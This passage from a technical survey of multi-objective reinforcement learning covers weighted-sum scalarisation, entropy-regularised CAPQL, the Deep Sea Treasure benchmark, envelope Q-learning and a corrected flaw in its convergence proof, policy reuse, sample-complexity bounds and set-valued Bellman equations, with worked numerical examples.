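Ruling out randomness also makes the computation harder. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy achieves a given value vector takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy does so is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) show that the deterministic problem remains NP-complete with only two objectives.

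### Why the learner lands on a corner

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove that the attainable set is convex for randomised stationary policies and conclude that the weighted sum is not the limiting factor. They aimed to correct reinforcement learning researchers who continued to describe the attainable set of stationary policies as irregular and blamed weighted sums for missing parts of the front. Chatterjee and colleagues had already derived the convexity result, in a paper that Lu and colleagues do not cite.

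Lu and colleagues give two proofs. The first adjusts a policy in small steps so that its value vector moves along the line towards another policy's. It starts from policies that are not optimal under any weights, then extends the result to the rest of the set by taking a limit. In the two-action example above, every policy is optimal at equal weights, so the first proof has no policy to start from and, as written, does not cover the case. The second proof, which uses discounted frequencies and a 1983 theorem by the operations researcher Lodewijk Kallenberg, does not have this gap.

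Their own example shows why training with a weighted sum still performs badly. There are two states, and whatever the agent does, it stays put or moves to the other state with equal probability. In the first state the actions pay (1, 5) or (5, 1), and in the second (10, 1) or (5, 2). With γ = 0.5, the value from the first state works out as 1.5 times the average reward there plus 0.5 times the average reward in the second state. The best value vectors are then:

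| Weight on the first objective | Best value vector from the first state |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| Above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

The Pareto front consists of these three corners and the two straight edges that join them. Someone who wants (9.5, 5), the midpoint of the lower edge, must set the weight to exactly 1/2. Even then, every policy on that edge has the same weighted sum, so the learner may return any of them. A slightly different weight, or a small error in the estimates, moves the result to a corner. Most algorithms also tend to return deterministic policies, which in this example can only produce corners.

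The example also shows that improving a policy one state at a time, which works for a single reward, can fail for vectors. An agent that chooses each action with probability one half has the value (8.25, 5.25) from the first state. Changing the probabilities in either state alone raises one objective and lowers the other. But if the agent takes the first action with probability 0.625 in the first state and always takes it in the second, the value rises to (8.75, 5.75). From the second state, the same change moves the value from (12.75, 3.75) to (16.25, 3.25), so the second objective gets worse. A policy may therefore be dominated from one starting state even though no other policy is at least as good from every state. Feinstein and colleagues also prove that if a designer picks an attainable vector separately for each starting state, there may be no single policy that achieves them all.

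### Adding a concave term to the reward

To stop the learner from jumping between corners, Lu and colleagues add the same bonus to every component of the reward. The bonus is α times a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, which curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. They use entropy, −Σ p log p, which is largest when the agent spreads its choices evenly. They prove that each list of weights then has a unique best value vector, that this vector changes continuously with the weights, and that varying the weights covers the whole front of the modified problem.

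For a single decision and weights that sum to 1, the best policy with the entropy bonus takes each action with probability proportional to exp(weighted sum / α). For the dam operator's choice between A, B, C and D, this formula gives the following averages.

| Weight on irrigation | No bonus | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | (0, 10) | (1.19, 8.81) | (4.35, 5.14) |
| 0.50 | A and C tie | (5.00, 5.00) | (4.74, 4.74) |
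| 0.51 | (10, 0) | (8.81, 1.19) | (5.14, 4.35) |
| 0.60 | (10, 0) | (10.00, 0.00) | (8.10, 1.55) |

With α = 1, a small change in the weight has only a small effect. However, the agent sometimes takes B and D, so its average of (4.74, 4.74) is worse than the (5, 5) from a coin toss between A and C. The covered front is therefore that of the modified problem, and policies on it may be dominated in the original problem. A smaller α reduces this loss but increases sensitivity to the weight again.

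Lu and colleagues build this bonus into an algorithm called CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning). One neural network estimates vector Q-values and another chooses actions, and both take the objective weights as input. At each training step, the algorithm samples weights and updates both networks by the rules of soft actor-critic, a standard single-reward method that already uses an entropy bonus. Lu and colleagues argue that CAPQL converges because soft actor-critic converges for each fixed list of weights. But that convergence theorem is for values stored in a table and does not cover a network that has to handle many lists of weights at once.

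Lu and colleagues ran experiments on four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They split each robot's usual reward into two to four parts, such as forward movement, a penalty for using the motors and a bonus for staying upright. They trained each method five times, for about a million steps, and tested it on ten randomly sampled lists of weights. CAPQL had the highest average weighted return on all four robots. On Hopper they also tried α at 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8. Larger values made learning faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at 0.8.

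Two of the three competing methods were at a disadvantage because they could choose from only five control levels per motor (two for Humanoid) and stored 4,000 past transitions, while CAPQL stored a million. The fairest comparison is with the third, a continuous-action version of Yang and colleagues' method, which shared CAPQL's main settings. CAPQL beat it too and varied far less between training runs.

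These results show that CAPQL learns well, but they provide little evidence about whether it reaches the points between corners. A corner policy already maximises the weighted return, so reaching the points in between cannot increase it. The tests also left out extreme preferences, using only weights within 22.5 degrees of the equal-weights direction. Better evidence comes from the two-state example, where Lu and colleagues plotted the learned value vectors. Without the bonus, the estimates fluctuated around the three corners, but with α between 0.1 and 0.5 they spread out along the front.

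*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the convexity result to justify training with weighted sums alone. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on the result. It points out that a recent method for maximising one objective under constraints on the others amounts to using a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

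### The Deep Sea Treasure benchmark

Researchers often test these limits on Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world that Vamplew and others introduced. A submarine starts in the top left corner and moves up, down, left or right. Every step subtracts 1 from the time objective, and the run ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, which are worth more the farther away they are. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* that the task is simple because it is deterministic and the submarine can enter only 60 cells, so a table of Q-values needs about 240 entries.

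The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto optimal among deterministic policies, but *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that with the original treasure values, only two of the ten policies are optimal for some choice of weights. *gTLO* (2022) reports that a learner with linear weights converged to the two ends of the front in ten training runs of 250,000 steps. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* found the same result, with discounted values for treasure and time of (1, −1) at one end and (18.61, −8.64) at the other. The two ends still scored well on hypervolume, a common measure of the area that the discovered vectors dominate, so a high hypervolume does not show that a method has found most of the front.

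One of the policies in the dent has value (6.78, −7.46) for treasure and time. A submarine that goes for the farthest treasure about 85% of the time and the nearest one otherwise has the same average time penalty but a higher average treasure, about 15.9. If only averages matter and random choices are acceptable, the weighted sum misses nothing useful. For a submarine that makes a single trip, the policies in the dent may still be the best ones.

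Results on this benchmark depend heavily on the version. *gTLO* observes that several evaluations of linear methods used versions whose fronts have no dents, and that on the original version those methods would find only the two ends of the front. Vamplew and colleagues use a version called DST-Mixed, whose front has several dents. Only four of its ten Pareto-optimal deterministic policies are best for some choice of weights.

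### Equal steps in the weights

Even without dents, evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced policies. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the treasure values of a convex version, in which linear weights can in principle find every policy. The shortest routes take between 1 and 19 steps. Without discounting, the best choice at each weight is:

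| Weight on treasure | Treasure | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.21 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.21 to 0.38 | 8.2 | 3 |
| 0.38 to 0.44 | 11.5 | 5 |
| 0.44 to 0.48 | 14.0 | 7 |
| 0.48 to 0.50 | 15.1 | 8 |
| 0.50 to 0.53 | 16.1 | 9 |
| 0.53 to 0.59 | 19.6 | 13 |
| Only at 10/17 (about 0.588), in a tie | 20.3 | 14 |
| 0.59 to 0.61 | 22.4 | 17 |
| Above 0.61 | 23.7 | 19 |

The policies that reach the nearest and farthest treasures are best over about 60% of the range of weights. A designer who tries the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets one of these two policies seven times, and finds only six of the ten policies in all. The slopes between neighbouring points on the front determine the weights at which the best policy changes, so the more sharply the front bends at a policy's point, the wider the range of weights over which that policy is best.

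In *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé found a similar imbalance in another convex version and proposed a search that avoids wasted training. If one policy is best at two weights, it is also best at every weight between them. Their method therefore trains at both ends of the weight range and splits an interval only when its ends give different policies.

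When a bonus such as entropy makes the front smooth, the value vector moves along it continuously but at an uneven rate as the weight changes. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, measure how far the vector has moved along the front when the weight reaches w, and divide by the front's total length to get Φ(w). To obtain N + 1 evenly spaced policies, they choose the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. If the dam operator has only A and C and uses an entropy bonus with α = 1, the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give average irrigation of about 0, 0.07, 5, 9.93 and 10. Weights of 0, 0.445, 0.5, 0.555 and 1 give evenly spaced results.

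Φ is usually unknown in advance, so Jiang and colleagues alternate between training at the current weights and re-estimating Φ from the results. *SURFACE* (2026) also adjusts the weights to the shape of the front. On Deep Sea Treasure, the average distance from points on the true front to the nearest discovered point was 0.026, compared with 0.077 with uniform weights.

### Units change the choice

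Multiplying an objective by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that constant. In the convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, equal weights produce a tie between the treasures 8 and 9 steps away. If the designer counts time in half-steps, the time penalty doubles, and equal weights make the treasure 3 steps away optimal. If the designer divides each objective by its range on the front, 23 for treasure and 18 for time, equal weights make the treasure 5 steps away optimal. A weight can therefore express how much an objective matters only once the objective's scale is fixed.

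Rescaling an objective by a positive constant changes which weights lead to a given policy, but not which policies are best under some positive weights. A designer who knows the constant can cancel it by dividing that objective's weight by it, but designers often don't know in advance how large each objective's returns will be.

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) replaces the weights with a limit on how strongly each objective can influence a policy update, so the preferences don't depend on the scale of the rewards. On Deep Sea Treasure, this method found all ten points on the front, while a weighted-sum version of the same learner found eight. According to the paper, the weighted-sum version would probably have found the other two with better-chosen weights.

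## Can one Q-function serve every choice of weights?

A Q-function that takes the weights as an input can, in principle, give the best weighted sum for every choice of weights. For exact backups on a table, this follows from the scalar Bellman equation, although the convergence proof that later papers build on contains a wrong step. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, so the evidence for them is experimental. With a simulator, the number of samples needed for all weights at once grows only logarithmically with the number of objectives.

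### Weights as an input

A designer who doesn't know the weights in advance could train a separate agent for each weight vector, but this is slow, and evenly spaced weight vectors often lead to the same policy. The alternative is to learn a single function Q(s, a, w), which returns the vector Q-value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy for weights w. Given w, the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum w·Q(s, a, w).

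*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced a neural network of this kind, the conditioned network, for tasks where the weights change while the agent is working, as when the price of fuel rises. In 2005 Natarajan and Tadepalli had handled such changes with tables. They stored each policy they learned along with its value vector, and when the weights changed they resumed learning from the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. The conditioned network replaces this store. For weights w, its training target is

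r + γ Q(s′, a*, w), where a* has the highest w·Q(s′, a′, w)

The network trains on each past experience twice, once with the current objective weights and once with weights drawn at random from those encountered earlier. Training only on the current weights could make it forget the policies for the others.

The memory of past experiences causes a similar problem. A dam operator who has favoured irrigation for a year has recorded many runs with returns near (10, 0) and few that show how to prevent floods. The paper's remedy is diverse experience replay, which keeps a second memory of complete runs and prefers those whose return vectors are far apart.

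The test task was Minecart, in which a cart digs two kinds of ore from five mines, sells them at a base and burns fuel on the way. The weights are the prices of the ores and the fuel, and the possible weights fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. The conditioned network adapted quickly when prices changed rarely but abruptly, and reached optimal policies when prices changed regularly. Diverse replay improved every method compared.

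### Searching under other weights

The conditioned network's target for w uses only vectors that the network gives for w. Envelope Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues published in 2019, also considers the vectors for all other weights w′:

(TQ)(s, a, w) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a*, w*) ], where a* and w* together maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′)

The envelope update searches over w′ for more candidates but still scores them all with the weights w. Suppose that early in training the estimates for the next state are swapped, so that the network gives (0, 10) for weights of 0.7 on irrigation and 0.3 on flood safety, and (10, 0) for weights of 0.3 and 0.7. For the first weights, the conditioned network's update copies (0, 10), which scores 3. The envelope update also finds (10, 0), which scores 7, and copies that instead. The agent can therefore use a good policy that it discovered while pursuing other weights.

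Yang and colleagues train their network with two losses. Write y for the vector target that the operator produces. Loss A is the squared distance between y and the network's vector, and loss B is the absolute difference between their weighted sums:

Loss A = ‖y − Q(s, a, w)‖²

Loss B = | w·y − w·Q(s, a, w) |

Loss A is hard to minimise because the best vector jumps from one policy's value to another's as the weights change. Loss B changes more smoothly, but many vectors have the same weighted sum, so loss B alone does little to identify the right one. Training therefore minimises (1 − λ) × loss A + λ × loss B and raises λ slowly from 0 to 1. Early on, loss A moves the vectors towards returns that some policy can achieve, and later loss B improves their weighted sums.

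### A wrong step in the convergence proof

Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two tables by the largest difference in weighted sums:

d(Q, Q′) = max | w·Q(s, a, w) − w·Q′(s, a, w) |

The maximum is over all states, actions and weights. Their convergence proof depends on a theorem that each backup shrinks this distance by the factor γ. The theorem is false as stated. Its proof correctly bounds the distance after a backup by γ times the largest value of

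| w·Q(s′, a′, w′) − w·Q′(s′, a′, w′) |

and then equates that largest value with d(Q, Q′). But d scores each vector only with the weights under which the table stores it, while this expression scores a vector stored under w′ with different weights w.

A counterexample with two objectives and zero rewards shows that the backup is not a contraction under d. Let Q be zero everywhere, and let Q′(s, a, w) = 10(w₂, −w₁). The weighted sum of Q′ under its own weights is 10(w₁w₂ − w₂w₁) = 0, so d(Q, Q′) = 0. When both tables are backed up at the weights (1, 0), Q stays at zero. The search over Q′ selects the vector stored under the weights (0, 1), which is (10, 0) and scores 10, so the backed-up weighted sum is 10γ, or 9 at γ = 0.9. The distance between the tables has therefore grown from zero to at least 10γ, whereas a contraction would have kept it at zero.

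The conclusion of the proof survives, by a derivation that is not in Yang and colleagues' paper. For each state s and each list of weights w, let u(s, w) be the largest weighted sum among all the vectors stored for s:

u(s, w) = max w·Q(s, a, w′), over all actions a and all stored weights w′

After one exact backup, the entry for action a under weights w′ is the average of r plus γ times the vector that the search chose for w′ in the next state. Scored with w, that chosen vector is worth at most u(s′, w), because u is the maximum over everything stored there. When w′ equals w, it is worth exactly u(s′, w), because the search was looking for the vector that w scores highest. So the highest score that action a can have after the backup is E[ w·r + γ u(s′, w) ], and

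new u(s, w) = max over a of E[ w·r + γ u(s′, w) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman backup for the single reward w·r. For every choice of weights, u therefore converges to the best attainable weighted value, and each backup multiplies its largest error by at most γ. The quantity the agent uses, w·Q(s, a, w), equals E[ w·r + γ u(s′, w) ] after each backup, so it also converges. After n backups, its error is at most γⁿ times the largest initial error in u.

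In the counterexample, the correct values are all zero. The error of Q′, measured by d, starts at 0, jumps to 9 after one backup, and then falls to 8.1, 7.29 and so on. The error in u starts at 10 and shrinks by a tenth with each backup. As with fixed weights, the guarantee covers the weighted sums, but the vectors can still depend on how ties are broken.

### What sampled weights and neural networks lose

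No program can search over infinitely many lists of weights, so envelope Q-learning samples a few at each update and searches only those. If the lists come from a finite collection and every entry keeps receiving exact backups, the weighted sums still converge. Overestimates shrink because no candidate is worth more than u, and underestimates shrink because the sampled lists include w, so the search always considers the vectors stored under w. Searching fewer lists slows convergence but does not change the limit.

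When the weights can take any value in a continuous range, a table would almost never update the same entry twice. A network must estimate the values at most weights from those at nearby weights, and the derivation above doesn't cover errors in that step. Yang and colleagues argue that if each round of training brings the network within ε of the exact backup, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9. Their argument again relies on the false contraction. It can be repaired if ε bounds the error of the stored vectors under every list of weights, but a bound on loss B is too weak, because loss B evaluates each vector only under its own weights.

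Loss B therefore misses the same errors as the distance d. If the correct vector is (0, 0) and the network gives 10(w₂, −w₁), loss B is zero, yet a search at other weights can select the wrong vector and copy it. Loss A would penalize this error, but its share of the total loss falls to zero by the end of training. Whether this does harm in practice has to be tested by experiment.

Searching over more candidates also increases the upward bias from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate averages about 0.56. With 32 lists of weights there are 64 candidates, and the largest would average about 2.3. One network's errors at similar weights are far from independent, so the real bias is smaller. Yang and colleagues also use double Q-learning, a standard technique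 that reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and valuing it with another.

### How the envelope method performed

In 2019 Yang and colleagues compared their method with the conditioned network on four tasks, training each five times. One task, Fruit Tree Navigation, is a binary tree whose leaves each carry a vector of six nutrients. At depth 6 it has 64 leaves, and each is best under some weights. Coverage combines the share of the method's solutions that are optimal with the share of optimal solutions that it found, and is at most 1. Two of the other tasks were a dialogue system for booking restaurants, with success and brevity as objectives, and the video game Super Mario Bros., with five objectives.

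| Task | Measure | Conditioned network | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex version | Coverage | 0.989 ± 0.024 | 0.994 ± 0.001 |
| Fruit Tree, depth 6 | Coverage | 0.914 ± 0.044 | 0.987 ± 0.021 |
| Dialogue | Average utility | 2.38 ± 0.22 | 2.65 ± 0.22 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Average utility | 162.7 ± 77.7 | 321.2 ± 146.9 |

The Fruit Tree result is the most convincing, and the advantage persisted at depth 7, where both methods did worse. The Mario score roughly doubled, but the runs varied widely. Yang and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the last three tasks. A two-sided t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives about 0.01 for the Fruit Tree, 0.09 for dialogue and 0.07 for Mario, so they probably used one-sided tests.

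They also tested whether a trained agent could infer unknown weights from a single reward number, by keeping the network fixed and searching for the weights under which its policy earned the most reward. On the Fruit Tree, 15 runs were enough for the search to put 96% of the weight on protein when only protein counted, and 75% on vitamins when only vitamins counted. It was much less reliable on Mario, even with 100 runs. It gave the most weight to staying alive when only time counted, and to collecting coins when only defeating enemies counted.

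### Changing the rule for choosing actions

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) keeps one network for all weights but changes how the update chooses the next action. The update takes the action with the highest product of the weighted sum and the cosine of the angle between the weights and the vector Q-value. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

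Their example has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and two actions worth (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so an ordinary update selects the second action, even though the first objective has the larger weight. The cosines are about 0.75 and 0.12, so the new rule selects the first action. That may be what the designer wanted, but it doesn't maximise the weighted sum. The two rules disagree because of the units. If the second objective is divided by 10, the weighted sums become 0.82 and 0.19, and an ordinary update also selects the first action.

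Basaklar and colleagues state that their operator is a contraction and converges to the optimal values. Their proof assumes that the chosen action has the highest weighted sum, but their own example contradicts this. The contraction fails in a small case. At weights (1, 0), actions worth (4, 3) and (3.2, 0) tie under the new rule, because 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 × 1. A tiny change in the estimates can switch which one the update copies, so the copied weighted sum jumps between 4 and 3.2. If the second action were worth (3.3, 0), the rule would choose it over (4, 3), even though (4, 3) is better in both objectives.

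Before the main training, the working algorithm trains at a few key weights, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and records the direction of the value vector it reaches at each. It then replaces the weights in the cosine with a direction interpolated from these. If training at (1, 0) had led to (4, 3), the rule would correctly choose (4, 3) over (3.3, 0). But actions with different weighted sums can still tie, so the proof has the same gap.

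PD-MORL nevertheless performed well in experiments. It covered a larger hypervolume than the envelope method on Deep Sea Treasure (241.7 against 227.9) and on the Fruit Tree at depth 6 (9,299 against 8,428) and depth 7 (11,420 against 6,395). On five simulated robots, with six runs each, it had a larger average hypervolume than PG-MORL on all but the Hopper. PG-MORL trains a separate network for every policy, so for the Walker it needed 263 networks with 2.8 million parameters in total, while PD-MORL used one network with 340,000.

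PD-MORL also differs from the envelope method in its preliminary training and its exploration, which uses parallel processes that each cover part of the range of weights. The comparison therefore can't show how much the cosine contributed. On the Hopper, Basaklar and colleagues blame the preliminary training, which found solutions that represented the front poorly.

### Deep methods in 2026

Researchers have recently questioned whether weighted sums are the right target for a single network, because a network usually represents gradual changes more easily than jumps between corners of the front. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) instead choose an ideal point at least as good as any attainable value in every objective, multiply the shortfall in each objective by its weight, and minimise a smooth approximation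 to the largest weighted shortfall.

For the dam, take (10, 10) as the ideal point and allow random choices between A and C. With a weight of w on irrigation, minimising the exact largest shortfall gives an average of (10w, 10(1 − w)). Moving the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 moves this average from (5, 5) to (5.1, 4.9), whereas maximising the weighted sum at 0.51 gives (10, 0). Kubo and colleagues prove that, for the smooth version, each list of positive weights has exactly one best value vector. This vector is always Pareto optimal, and it changes gradually with the weights as long as none is too close to zero. Every point on the front is best for some weights. These results are for finite processes with randomised policies, with the utility applied to average returns, as in scalarised expected return (SER).

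Their algorithm still solves a weighted-sum problem at each step. It measures the current policy's value vector, gives more weight to the objectives with the largest weighted shortfalls, and improves the policy for those new weights while penalising large changes from the previous policy. After k steps, the utility loss is at most a constant divided by k. CAPQL's constant bonus also smooths the front, but it changes the problem and can lead to a dominated policy. The penalty here limits the size of each step, so the final answer is optimal for the original problem.

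The neural version has one network for vector Q-values and another for the policy, and both take the weights as input. On eight tasks from the MO-Gymnasium collection, it had the best average rank for hypervolume among recent methods. Kubo and colleagues offer no theory for this version. The neural version also has to estimate the ideal point from data, and an error in that estimate changes which policy the given weights select.

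### Storing a few policies and combining them

A designer can also store a small set of policies and use them for all weights. Optimistic linear support chooses the weights at which to train. Suppose the dam has an undiscovered policy E worth (6, 6). Training at the two extreme weights finds A, worth (10, 0), and C, worth (0, 10). If w is the weight on irrigation, the higher of their two scores is lowest at w = 0.5, where both score 5. The method trains next at this crossing point, called a corner weight, and finds E, which scores 6. E ties with C at w = 0.4 and with A at w = 0.6, so the method trains at those weights too. It finds nothing that scores above 6 and stops after five runs.

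No other weights need checking, because the best attainable score is the maximum of straight lines in w, one for each policy, and is therefore convex. If the best score is 6 at both 0.4 and 0.6, it can't be more than 6 anywhere in between. Convexity also limits how much a run at an untried weight could improve the score. After three runs, the designer knows that the best score is 6 at w = 0.5 and 10 at w = 1, so it can be at most 6.8 at w = 0.6. The designer already has a policy that scores 6 there, so another run could gain at most 0.8. By symmetry the same limit holds at 0.4, so a designer who can accept a loss of 0.8 could stop after three runs. This assumes that each run finds the true optimum for its weights.

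Mossalam and others used corner weights with deep Q-networks in 2016, training a separate network for each corner weight. Yang and colleagues built another baseline by combining the corner-weight search with the conditioned network. It reached a coverage of 0.751 on Deep Sea Treasure, but they left it out of the Fruit Tree and Mario tests because computing the corner weights becomes intractable with more than three objectives.

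Stored policies can also earn more in combination than any one of them does alone. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and takes one reward in each, without discounting. The first room offers (5, 0) or (0, 4), and the second offers (4, 0) or (0, 5). One stored policy always maximises the first objective and earns (9, 0), and the other always maximises the second and earns (0, 9). At equal weights each is worth 4.5. Generalised policy improvement evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

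action = the a that maximises the largest of w·Q¹(s, a), w·Q²(s, a), …

Here Q¹ and Q² are the vector Q-values of the stored policies. In the first room, taking (5, 0) and then following the second policy is worth 5, more than any alternative, so the agent takes (5, 0). In the second room it takes (0, 5). It ends with (5, 5), worth 5, without further training.

The combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state. Let q(s, a) be the largest weighted sum that any stored policy gives for action a in state s. In the next state, the combined policy's action has a q-value at least as high as that of any stored policy's action, so backing up q under the combined policy gives at least q. Repeated backups never lower the values, and they converge to the combined policy's true values. In the literature on transferring skills between tasks, the vector Q-values are called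 successor features when the reward components describe features of the task.

The combined policy can still miss the optimum. Suppose the dam operator can choose A or C at once, or first start a project that leads to a choice between (9, 0), (0, 9) and (6, 6). After starting the project, the stored irrigation policy would take (9, 0) and the stored safety policy (0, 9). At equal weights, the project is worth 4.5 under either policy, less than the 5 from A or C, so the combined policy never starts it. Training at the corner weight of 0.5 finds the policy that starts the project and takes (6, 6), which is worth 6. In 2022 and 2023, Lucas Alegre and others combined the two methods, using corner weights to choose what to train and generalised policy improvement to choose actions.

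The envelope operator makes the same comparison during learning, with a stored policy for each list of weights. Generalised policy improvement assumes that the stored vectors are the true values of policies, whereas the envelope operator uses estimates that may not yet match the values of any policy.

### How much data do all weights need?

Most theory on how much data is needed assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. For a single known reward between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of the best takes about SAH³/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and H = 1/(1 − γ).

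In *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models*, Zhou, Chen and Gu (2020) gave what they believed was the first finite-data analysis for several objectives. Their algorithm draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and runs envelope value iteration on the estimated model. About mSAH³/ε² samples are enough to bring every weighted sum w·Q(s, a, w) within ε of its correct value with high probability. The reward vectors must be known in advance, and the absolute values of the weights must sum to at most 1.

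Part of Zhou and colleagues' proof relies on the false contraction, but the recursion for u gives the same bound. The algorithm starts with 1/(1 − γ) in every component, so the initial error in u is at most 1/(1 − γ). After T backups, the error is at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, 66 backups bring the error below 0.01 for any number of objectives. The rest of the proof compares the estimated model with the real one and does not use the contraction.

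Small errors in the Q-values can cause a larger loss in the policy's value. If every weighted sum is within ε of its correct value, an agent that picks the action with the highest sum can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 2 on a scale where the best possible value is 10.

Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, bounds the loss of the policies themselves, for all weights and all starting states at once. The number of samples is about

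(SAH³/ε²) × min{ S, log(em) }

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. Wang proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, even if it chooses its queries as it goes and uses randomised policies with memory. Going from 2 objectives to 100 multiplies the earlier bound by 50 but this one by only about 3.3, as long as there are at least six states.

The logarithm comes from a sampling argument. Drawing objectives at random in proportion to their weights and averaging their rewards approximates the weighted sum of all the rewards. With 400 state-action pairs, some average of 369 draws is within 0.1 of the true weighted reward at every pair, whether there are ten objectives or ten thousand. With k draws from m objectives there are at most mᵏ possible averages. A guarantee of accuracy for all of them at once depends on their number only through its logarithm, which is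 at most k log m.

Doing this once at the final accuracy would need so many draws that the bound would grow by a factor of about H²/ε². Wang avoids this by starting with a coarse approximation and adding a series of finer corrections. The finer corrections have more possible values but vary less, and the two effects roughly cancel. The limit is S because a dataset S times larger is enough for every possible reward function, however many objectives there are.

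Wang's learner stores the samples and plans again for each new list of weights, so it does not use a single Q-function for all of them. The bound covers the number of samples but not computing time. Because it contains a constant of about a million, it shows how the number of samples needed grows but not how large a real dataset should be.

Without a simulator, the agent has to reach each state by acting. Wu, Braverman and Yang studied this case in 2021, for tasks of fixed length where the weights are revealed only after exploration. According to Wang, their method needs about min{m, S} × SAH³/ε² episodes, where H is now the length of an episode. They also stated a lower bound proportional to min{m, S}, which would mean that extra objectives require far more than a logarithmic increase in episodes. Wang found that a lemma behind this lower bound fails as stated. When the weights add up to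 1, all the actions in its construction are within 2ε/m of each other, so with two or more objectives an agent can pick any of them and stay within the allowed error.

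## Can the Bellman equation be solved for all trade-offs at once?

A Bellman equation can cover every trade-off at once, and repeated backups converge to its solution. The value table holds a set of vectors for each state instead of just one, so the designer doesn't have to choose weights or a utility function until learning is over. The main difficulty is that these sets can grow exponentially with the number of steps and become infinite in tasks that never end. Practical methods therefore round the vectors, store only some of them, or search for them one at a time.

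### One backup on sets

The algorithm in White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* starts with a single zero vector in every state. In each round it rebuilds every state's set in four steps:

1. For each action, pick one stored vector from each possible next state and discount it.
2. Average the picked vectors by the transition probabilities and add the reward vector. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
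3. Pool the results for all actions.
4. Discard every vector that another one dominates.

Suppose γ is 0.8 and a state has two actions, a and b. Action a gives reward (1, 1) and leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Action b gives reward (4, 3) and always leads to Y. The set for X is {(20, 0), (0, 20)}, and the set for Y is {(10, 0), (5, 5), (0, 10)}.

Under action a, each picked vector counts with a factor of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Picking (20, 0) from X and (10, 0) from Y gives (1, 1) + (8, 0) + (4, 0) = (13, 1). The six combinations are:

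| | (10, 0) from Y | (5, 5) from Y | (0, 10) from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) from X | (13, 1) | (11, 3) | (9, 5) |
| (0, 20) from X | (5, 9) | (3, 11) | (1, 13) |

Action b gives (12, 3), (8, 7) and (4, 11). In the pool of nine vectors, (12, 3) dominates (11, 3) and (4, 11) dominates (3, 11), so seven remain.

The sets grow because the second step multiplies their sizes. With two actions, two possible next states for each, and n vectors in every set, a backup produces 2n² candidates. If no candidate dominates another, sets that start with one vector each grow to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than two billion vectors after five rounds.

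### Following a chosen vector

Suppose the designer chooses (9, 5) from the seven vectors. The agent must take action a, then aim for (20, 0) if it lands in X and for (0, 10) if it lands in Y. Aiming for an arbitrary vector on the next state's front may not work. For example, aiming for (20, 0) in X and (5, 5) in Y gives an average of (11, 3), which is worse than the (12, 3) available from action b, although both targets are on the fronts of their own states. The agent therefore has to remember its target and, at each step, replace it with the matching vector for the state it has reached.

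Carrying a target is a form of memory, and White's theorem is wrong because it considers only policies without memory, which depend on just the current state and the time. Mifrani gives an example with two states, two actions and three decisions, in which White's equations produce 13 vectors for the first state. A search through all 64 of White's policies finds only six Pareto-optimal vectors. The other seven, such as (30.0, −7.8), require different actions in the same state at the same time, depending on how the process got there. A search through the 16,384 policies that can also remember past states finds all 13. The equations are always correct for policies with this memory. Mifrani proves that they are also correct for White's policies if the transitions are deterministic or there are at most two decisions.

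### Which sets solve the equation?

Feinstein and colleagues allow randomised policies and study whole value functions, each of which lists one policy's value vectors from every starting state. Let V\* be the set of value functions of all randomised policies that depend on the current state and the time. A decision rule gives the action probabilities in every state for one step. The operator F puts one step in front of every function in a set V:

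F(V) = { the function s ↦ E[ r + γ v(s′) ], for every decision rule and every v in V }

The set-valued Bellman equation is V\* = F(V\*). It holds because adding a first step to a policy or removing its first step gives another policy.

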